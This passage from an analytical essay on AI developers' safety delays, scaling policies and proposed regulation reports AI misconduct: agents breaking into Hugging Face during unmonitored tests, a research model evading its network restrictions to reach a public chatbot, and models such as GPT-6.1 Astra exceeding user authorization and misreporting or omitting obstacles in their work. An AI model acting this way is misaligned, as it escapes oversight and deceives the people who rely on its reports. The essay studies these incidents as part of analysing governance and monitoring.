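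Robinson's remedy has its own problems. Borrowing from nuclear engineering is open to Byrnes's objection that nobody can fully specify what a highly capable AI should do. Robinson also demands new science without saying how to tell when there is enough of it, so his demand could justify waiting forever. The Hugging Face breach fits his description of a company that fixes problems late better than it fits his criticism of releasing models early, because a developer could give up iterative deployment altogether and still run its internal tests without monitors.

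### Why risk work loses to product goals

Ordinary software teams face the same pressures on a smaller scale. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different team building AI agents for customers or staff. In interviews of about an hour, each developer ranked five risks they had rated as relevant to their product, explained the order, and described how their team had tried to control one risk.

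Developers paid most attention to risks that threatened the product. Fourteen gave priority to risks that would make the agent worse at its task, 13 to risks that would deter users, and 12 to failures that could be severe after deployment. Eleven mentioned the legal or financial consequences of breaking regulations. The developers gave much less thought to harm to people beyond the product itself, such as lost jobs. One developer postponed addressing the risk that an agent might exploit its users' trust because it came late in the team's "road map".

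The developers also described what held risk work back:

| Obstacle | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Extra engineering work | 22 |
| Risk belonged to another team or lay outside their job | 15 |
| Safeguards made the agent less useful | 12 |
| Other business priorities | 10 |
| Time pressure | 9 |
| Safeguards used more computing power, time or money | 6 |
| Other teams had different priorities | 6 |

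Only about a quarter of the developers mentioned time pressure, compared with 63% who mentioned engineering work. A later deadline would help with both, since engineers could use the time to build safeguards. But it would not help when a safeguard makes the product worse. The most common way to control an agent was to limit what it could do, by giving it fewer tools, fixing its steps in advance or making it ask permission. One developer said that the more a team limits an agent's tools, the less value the agent has. This lost performance is a form of safety tax, and it lasts as long as customers use the product.

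Extra time would also do little about risks that no team is responsible for. One developer depended on a tool with a security flaw, but the team that built the tool did not consider the flaw a priority. OpenAI had a similar gap between the team that saw the agents' activity in May and the leaders who handled the outage in July.

These developers were not training frontier models, and all of them worked for one company, which has an ethics board and its own system for governing AI. Lee and colleagues also chose people who had already worked on risks, so the sample leaves out teams that ignored risk altogether. Nine developers mentioned time pressure, but the other 26 may also have been short of time, because the counts only record who brought up a subject. The researchers who sorted the answers worked for IBM at the time, though they discussed the categories with colleagues who did not. The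 interviews are good evidence of how risk work loses out, but they give only weak support for estimates of how often this happens.

### How far to trust insiders

The Times's reporters saw the messages between OpenAI's staff and executives, so it is fairly certain that the warning was given and what it was about. The claim that OpenAI added no safeguards is less certain, because it comes from employees who spoke anonymously. People who leak messages also choose which ones to show, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses. However, OpenAI did not deny the exchange in the reply the newspaper reported, and the company's own report independently confirms that its monitors did not cover the tests.

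Satisfied employees have less reason to leave or to write essays, so people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of a company's staff. But their complaints go back years. Jan Leike, who helped to lead OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, left in 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune 2025). In the same year Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI, only about 16 remained. He said that those who left had not coordinated and were "individually giving up". Similar judgments reached separately are stronger evidence than one open letter with many signatures, although colleagues' opinions are not fully independent.

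Vague complaints deserve less weight than statements outsiders can check, such as Robinson's count of launches or a claim that nobody was monitoring a test. For example, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote in his letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but gave no specific reason for leaving.

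Claims are also more believable when someone with no grievance supports them. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, an engineer who had left the company gave a largely friendly account of it in 2025. When the engineer arrived and asked about the plan for the next quarter, there was none, because good ideas could come from anyone and research advanced step by step. Robinson describes much the same loose, fast-moving culture but, unlike the engineer, sees danger in it.

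Silence from the remaining staff is weak evidence that all is well. Many own shares whose value depends on the company's success. Until 2024, as Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox, OpenAI could take back the shares of departing employees who refused to sign a promise never to criticize it. In October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. Whether or not they broke the rules, their dismissal gives other staff a reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders.

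An outside investigation could test both OpenAI's account and its critics', but the one OpenAI allowed was narrow. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood. They studied what the agents did and did not examine managers' decisions. OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which was after the employees' e-mails, the sighting in May and the decision of 27 June. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour, and ideally to remove parts of the data and see whether the behaviour changes. Investigators could then test OpenAI's explanation about training.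 To find out whether a deadline influenced the staff on call, they would also have to interview those staff and read their messages.

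## What deliberate delays have cost AI developers

OpenAI continued testing after three warnings in 2026, but it and its main rivals have also held models back for safety reasons. Those decisions are the most direct evidence we have of what putting quality first costs a developer. The evidence is rough because most of the figures come from the companies, which want to look responsible to the public and competitive to investors.

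### Finished models that had to wait

Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022. TIME reported in 2024 that the company held the model back for more safety testing, partly because it feared setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million users within two months. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, having lost the chance to offer the first widely used chatbot. Nobody can calculate what that chance was worth, since an earlier Claude might not have been as popular as ChatGPT. The delay postponed the race by a few months at most, until ChatGPT launched.

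Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, a Swedish article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a safety concern at Anthropic in February 2025. Days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's safety team warned that the model might give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff to take the time they needed to assess the risk. The model proved less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it later that month. There is no public figure for what the extra testing cost. A company that checks every credible warning will spend time on some false alarms, and that time is part of the safety tax.

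Anthropic's losses from delaying Claude Mythos Preview are a little clearer. The company announced the model in April 2026 but considered it too dangerous for the public, so it gave access only to a small number of trusted organizations. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company. An unauthorized group still gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. In June the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to the Mythos and Fable models it had released publicly, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Any sales lost during that suspension did not result from a deliberate delay.

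Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to vetted cybersecurity experts, to keep it away from hackers while the company improved its safeguards. Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google, in its own assessment, could not rule out that the model had reached some of the company's danger thresholds. Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that Google promised wider access "as soon as possible" but set no date. The timing was awkward for Google, which had not launched a flagship model since November 2025 and had already delayed another, Gemini 3.5 Pro.

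The delay itself did some good, because early testers used Argon to find a flaw that exposed personal data in software used by hospitals around the world. Thousands of Google employees were already using the model, so Google gave up sales but could still use Argon for its own work. That internal use also meant the delay did not reduce dangers that arise inside the company.

### The model OpenAI never released

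On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond what users had authorized. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less likely than before to slacken when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions.

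OpenAI appears not to have given selected users access to GPT-6.1 Astra in October, although some reports say it did. In late October OpenAI was still directing customers with the hardest coding tasks to GPT-6.1 Sol and the older GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). On 17 November Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described GPT-6.1 Astra as scrapped. The reports of an October release may confuse it with GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that OpenAI had slowed that model's release to add safety tests and offered it first to a limited set of organizations on 3 September.

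OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improved Astra, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In the meantime, OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that the company planned to use the withheld model's base for further reinforcement learning, so it kept the benefit of the expensive pretraining.

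The extra weeks may not have fixed the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting their work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI made the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much the replacement improved on the withheld model.

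OpenAI also halted training, testing and tool use with its most powerful models that autumn, for a different reason. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Bloomberg reported on 17 November that training had only recently resumed, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access. This halt came on top of the two-week pause in August and probably disrupted more research than the decision to shelve one model.

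### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. The television station WPXI reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

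Anthropic is using the time to reorganize. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train its models and run them for customers. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before using major new algorithms in training, it also assesses whether they are safe and easy to monitor.

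Anthropic also waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before letting staff use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Staff may still use it for alignment, security and other safety work during that time. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Capability researchers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. Anthropic launched major models on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart. If it trained a frontier-advancing model that often, the newest one would be unavailable for capability research 29% of the time.

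Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had led to "costly delays", but he gave no figure.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and Chinese developers seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead and about an eighth of a 12-month lead. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a complete six-week stop would lose as much progress as a 12-week stop would have a year earlier.

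But Anthropic can still improve its existing models and use the chips it had reserved for pretraining on other work. The delay alone will therefore probably shorten its lead by less than six weeks, although moving so many experienced people to other projects could slow it further.

OpenAI has made a comparable change with its chips, reportedly moving 5% to 10% of its computing power to safety. Gan's model can be used to make a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose that OpenAI had been using 50% of its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety, as the developers in that model do, and took the whole amount from capability research. Under the model's square-root rule, capability research would slow by 5% to 11%, and a six-month project would take ten days to three weeks longer. The computing power available for safety would double or triple. OpenAI's real shares are not public,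 but the example shows that a developer that has been doing little safety research can greatly expand it with a modest loss of speed.

### What a late model costs in revenue

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, is a useful check on its essays because false statements to investors carry legal risk. More than 80% of its revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports. This shows that customers move quickly to new models, which makes a late release expensive. A six-month gap between models would still have cost Anthropic less than 80% of its revenue, since many customers would have stayed with an older Claude.

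A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Suppose that revenue kept growing at that rate, that all the growth came from new models, and that the delay pushed every later launch back by six weeks. With 13 weeks in a quarter, revenue at any moment would be lower by

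1 − 1.45^(−6 ÷ 13) = 15.8%.

At the third quarter's level, that is about $2.6 billion a quarter. Even if all of it were profit, it would be only 0.2% of a company worth $1.3 trillion. Under the expected-loss rule, Anthropic could justify losing that much for one quarter on self-interest alone if the delay cut the chance of losing the whole company by 0.2 percentage points. The calculation leaves out customers who switch to a rival and never return.

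Developers must keep paying some costs while they delay a model. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay regardless of how its business does. A delayed model may also face cheaper competition when it comes out. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months, which is how long Anthropic held Mythos back.

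### Why one day's share price proves little

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, closing at $106.45. Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus five weeks earlier that it had chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month", so the main news was already public before the shares began trading on 19 November. The rise may still mean that investors welcomed the decision, or at least did not mind it.

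Tech Trenches reports that MSCI, a company that compiles stock-market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay. The price was up about 7% in the morning, so roughly half of the day's rise came later.

The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. A 15.9% rise for a company worth about $1.3 trillion is more than $200 billion, which is an implausible value for six weeks of extra care. The shares were also volatile. The company was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading and lost about a third of that in less than two weeks. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei also proposed new laws for frontier developers, which investors may have expected to burden Anthropic's smaller rivals.

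Economists usually isolate an announcement's effect on a company's share price by comparing that day's movement with the share's normal movements and with those of similar shares on the same day. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days, too few to show how they normally moved. Even a reliable result would measure what investors expected to earn, which may have little to do with whether the delay made anyone safer.

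### Can caution pay for itself?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that responsible conduct brings commercial advantages. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in adopting it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, a developer that delays can offset part of the disadvantage by attracting better staff, and the disadvantage shrinks as rivals copy the delay.

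Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to seem a good fit for the job. Rivals would then overestimate how much those practices help with hiring. Amodei also gives no numbers, and his examples concern responsible practices in general. A recruit who admires Anthropic's published safety research might still leave if the company fell a year behind.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, so the warning doesn't establish that the measures have slowed Anthropic. But Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that the company was playing down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic also describes using AI to speed up AI development as essential to keeping up with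 rivals, and the 14-day wait restricts that use.

Anthropic's later success shows that losing first place doesn't have to ruin a company. Less than four years after ChatGPT overtook it, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. That fits the observation by Askell and colleagues that latecomers do better in many markets. It doesn't show that caution caused the success, because customers may have preferred Claude's work. Separating these explanations would require asking customers and recruits why they chose Anthropic, ideally before and after a delay.

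### Publicity, or cover for other problems?

Tech Trenches interprets the November delay as publicity. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one. The company's warnings about AI have repeatedly come close to a product launch or a financing event, and its main products were still released on time. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

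The coincidence of dates is weaker evidence of deliberate timing than it looks. Almost every day from early September to early December fell within two weeks of one of the two launches, the prospectus or the stock-market debut, so an essay published at random would probably have looked suspicious too. The post acknowledges that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate, and accepts that Anthropic did move something, because lying in a prospectus would be risky. The complaint about checking is stronger, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait and has not said that anyone else checks. The outside evaluators already working inside the company could confirm both the wait and the starting date if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

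A company can also describe an ordinary problem as caution. Large models need many chips to run, so a developer short of chips has a reason other than caution to limit access. From 4 March to 7 April, while Anthropic was holding Mythos back, it lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding tool. This would have saved computing power, but it is only weak evidence that chips were scarce. Google announced Argon before general release, which let it present a new flagship after a ten-month gap, whether or not the company was ready to serve everyone.

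With GPT-6.1 Astra, safety and product quality are hard to separate. Customers don't want an assistant that acts without permission and misreports its work, so releasing the model would have brought complaints and perhaps lost business. The safety tax was therefore smaller than the sales OpenAI gave up. This also makes holding back Astra weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that was dangerous to the world but pleasant to use. Mythos is a better test, because many customers would happily have bought a model whose main danger was to other people.

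### Are the delays too short to matter?

Six weeks is much shorter than the 1.3-year pause that Bostrom's models often recommend, but it could still have a measurable effect if safety research is as productive as Gan's scenario assumes. In that scenario, six weeks of research at the usual rate would reduce the later danger from the developer that did it by about 11%. If one of three developers waited and the others gained nothing from its findings, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74%, ignoring any added danger during the wait. That reduction is far larger than the 0.04 percentage points that justified a month's delay in the worked example, even after counting what the world loses by waiting. But the result depends on the same unmeasured rate of safety progress as the rest of Gan's figures.

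The work staff complete during a delay matters more than its length. Fixing known security flaws can reduce the danger of theft at once. Teaching a model to report honestly on its own work seems harder, and the replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra still had faults of that kind when it was released 50 days after Astra was shelved. Anthropic's promise to extend its delay if necessary may therefore matter more than the initial six weeks, because a fixed delay ends whether or not the work is finished. But Anthropic will judge for itself when the work is good enough, while its competitors continue to train models.

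## Company promises and rules that would bind every developer

In several of the race models, a developer slows down only if it expects its rivals to do the same. A company can try to create that expectation with a public promise, or a government can impose a common rule. Anthropic published the first detailed promise of this kind in September 2023 and withdrew its central commitment in February 2026. Proposals for a common rule followed later that year, but none had become law by early December.

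### How the promise worked

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) based its safety levels on rules that require laboratories to meet stricter standards when they handle more dangerous germs. It put its own models at level 2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet threaten a catastrophe, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a basic ability to act without human control.

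Anthropic had to make the weights of a level 3 model hard to steal before training it. Before the model's release, experts had to attack it and find no risk of catastrophe. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause training or delay the release. Anthropic expected this threshold version of quality first to require "substantial effort, investment, and planning".

At first, careless competitors hardly affected the promise. Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. Later versions gave rivals' conduct more weight, as GovAI describes:

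| Version | If Anthropic lacks the required safeguards | If rivals are careless |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | It pauses training or delays release | The promise stands, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | It does not train or release the model | It may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches the same danger level without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | It makes no general promise to pause | It need not meet its full safety recommendations alone |

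### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic changed its policy mainly because it expected competition to make its promise too burdensome, though no rival had yet forced it to choose between keeping the promise and staying competitive. The company acknowledged in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but nobody could tell for certain when a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not call the risk low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Meanwhile,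 US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards Anthropic was considering for later levels might also be impossible for a single company. RAND considers the strongest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies.

The promise also gave Anthropic a reason to decide that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would trigger a pause, and a company under pressure will be tempted to avoid one. Anthropic says that it applied the stricter safeguards anyway in ambiguous cases.

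The policy had some effect. To comply with level 3, Anthropic built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it put all the level 3 safeguards into use at what it calls reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. Anthropic kept its promise while the precautions were affordable, and withdrew it before reaching the levels where they might have cost too much.

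### What replaced it, and what critics made of the change

Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. The term covers models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields that affect international security. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if all its leading competitors can make such a case and it cannot.

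Leading US developers are usually only a few months apart, so the promise that covers a clear leader may seldom apply. The other promise requires strong evidence about every competitor, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, conditional restraint depends on seeing what rivals are doing, so these promises would be much more useful if outsiders could inspect every company.

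GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to the new policy. A pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, whereas a report in which the company admits a high risk but justifies the release will attract less attention. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies and might now weaken theirs. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. On reflection, GovAI preferred an honest, weaker policy to a strict one that the company would not follow, and it had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

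Some critics felt misled. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", although it had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had encouraged that impression by describing its commitment to pause, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

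One company's policy isn't enough to show that every such promise will fail. Anthropic later delayed its next model though no promise clearly required it to, so a company can evidently be careful by choice. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Dario Amodei presents Anthropic's recent measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Rivals therefore cannot count on those measures continuing.

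### Employees ask for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

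The letter would not have changed any developer's schedule. Its supporters argued that inspection methods and agreements take time to develop, and that governments that wait for an emergency will have only cruder options. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's endorsement, in which the company said that the world might need to control the pace of development "at some point in the future". Companies committed themselves to little by supporting this, because nobody had specified what would trigger a slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went slightly further on a podcast. According to Axios, he said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new abilities.

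In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown to begin. It proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

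### The White House accord

The agreement that followed was much weaker. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that each developer of frontier models should have:

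- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

These layers could help with failures like OpenAI's before the Hugging Face breach, because a board committee that hears directly from auditors is more likely to learn of warnings that staff have seen. But the accord does not limit speed, and developers can train or release a model without waiting for the audit. In Gan's modelling, such audits lower the risk without slowing the race.

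The accord also contains no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he expected the companies to police one another. The companies have a commercial reason to expose a rival's failures, but they can't see inside its laboratories.

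AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that the signatories already had most of these controls and had publicly asked for stricter federal oversight weeks before. The accord may therefore have changed very little inside the largest companies, but it gave critics a public standard to hold them to. The signatories also accepted that turning it into law might eventually make sense.

### A legal waiting period

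In his November 2026 essay, Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model, began using it internally, or were about to release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.

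The most specific proposed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily.

The effect on the schedule depends on how fast AI can build AI. If people still do most of the work and a new generation takes a year, researchers can keep using the previous model but not the newest one for two or three months. If a model could build a much better successor in a week, developers could go through 52 generations in a year without the rule. A 60-day wait after each would limit them to about five, and a 90-day wait to fewer than four. The rule would therefore delay development only slightly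 at an ordinary pace, and most when AI was rapidly building better AI. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was already seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

A developer could still sell a model during the wait, so it would lose much less revenue than in a general pause. But it could try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable", so a workable law would have to measure the total gain since the last wait. Inspectors would also have to decide which research counts as safety work, because some research, such as work on making a model follow instructions, can also make the model more useful.

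Amodei also wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds. A model that crossed one could not continue in training or go into use until its developer had improved safety to match. This would make quality first a legal requirement, and the pause would have no fixed end date. Amodei suggests no values for the thresholds, so nobody can calculate how long they would delay a developer. The rule might never apply if the thresholds were high, and it would amount to a ban if no current safety method could meet the required standard.

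Some people consider the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes careful developers can build AI safely. He promises to stop if he no longer believes this. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it or how he would find out he was wrong. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included every developer, since such a pause would not let authoritarian states get ahead.

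### How far may AI surpass people?

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. A developer could work at full speed below the limit but would have to stop there until it had shown this. Like Amodei's thresholds, this would make the schedule depend on evidence of safety.

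Such a limit needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of ten means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, the same as in a choice between ten equally likely options. Calculating perplexity takes little compute and doesn't require anyone to agree on a list of dangerous tasks.

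Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to manipulate, and would, if limited, push developers towards more reinforcement learning. That training can make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI says it also strengthened the cheating behind the Hugging Face breach. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore leave one source of danger unrestricted and encourage its use. Combining perplexity with tests of long tasks and hacking would cover more of a model's capabilities, but developers would have to agree on the tests.

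### What was in force in December 2026

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a developer's schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | In force; Anthropic can revise it | Delay only in limited situations |
| Safety reporting laws in California and the EU | In force | Time for reports, but no speed limit |
| Employees' letter | A request to the government | None |
| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | Time for audits, but no duty to wait for them |
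| Evaluators inside companies | At work in Anthropic by choice; OpenAI has also committed to them | Little direct delay |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | In use as an experiment | Two weeks without the newest model for capability research |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposed | Two to three months, possibly longer |
| Amodei's thresholds and the OpenAI leaders' limits | Proposed, without agreed values | A stop until safeguards are adequate |
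| Ban on superintelligence | Proposed in a bill | A permanent stop at a set level |

Governments also had some power over companies without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, disclosed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over how they contain their agents and disclose incidents. The FTC planned to demand documents and testimony, which the accord does not require companies to provide. An investigation can lead to penalties for past conduct and so make companies more careful, but it does not control how fast they develop their next models.

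### Do the largest companies gain from these rules?

When companies ask for regulation, critics often suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. AI Central argues that if Congress turned the accord into law, its signatories would already comply with rules they had written, while smaller developers would have to build the same controls from scratch. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has called the companies' safety campaign a "moat" to keep competitors out.

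Fixed costs favour large companies. Suppose that complying with a law costs $100 million a year. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year, so compliance would cost it 0.15% of revenue. A challenger with $500 million in annual revenue would pay 20%.

Amodei answers that the law should apply only to frontier companies. That would protect small firms, but not a challenger just large enough to train a frontier model. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" help those companies keep new competitors out. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. The FDA's bias towards delay gives this worry some support, since an agency that could extend a waiting period might show the same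 bias.

The capture argument applies better to the accord than to the waiting period. The signatories already did most of what the accord requires, so it requires little change from them. But the companies with the best models, and those that rely most on AI for their research, would lose most from a wait. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm even when they had complied with the regulations, whereas a company seeking protection would normally want the opposite.

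None of this rules out self-interest, since a reputation for caution can help Anthropic sell shares and hire staff. Its request for rules doesn't reveal its motive, because a company that feared a catastrophe and one that only wanted to exclude competitors would both want them. Lawmakers can avoid guessing at motives by asking how much each rule would burden its sponsors and whether independent people would write the technical standards.

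### Antitrust law and enforcement

A joint slowdown under Gan's common rule resembles a cartel in that it maximizes the developers' joint profits while customers wait longer for better models. Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from making private agreements of this kind, whatever their reasons.

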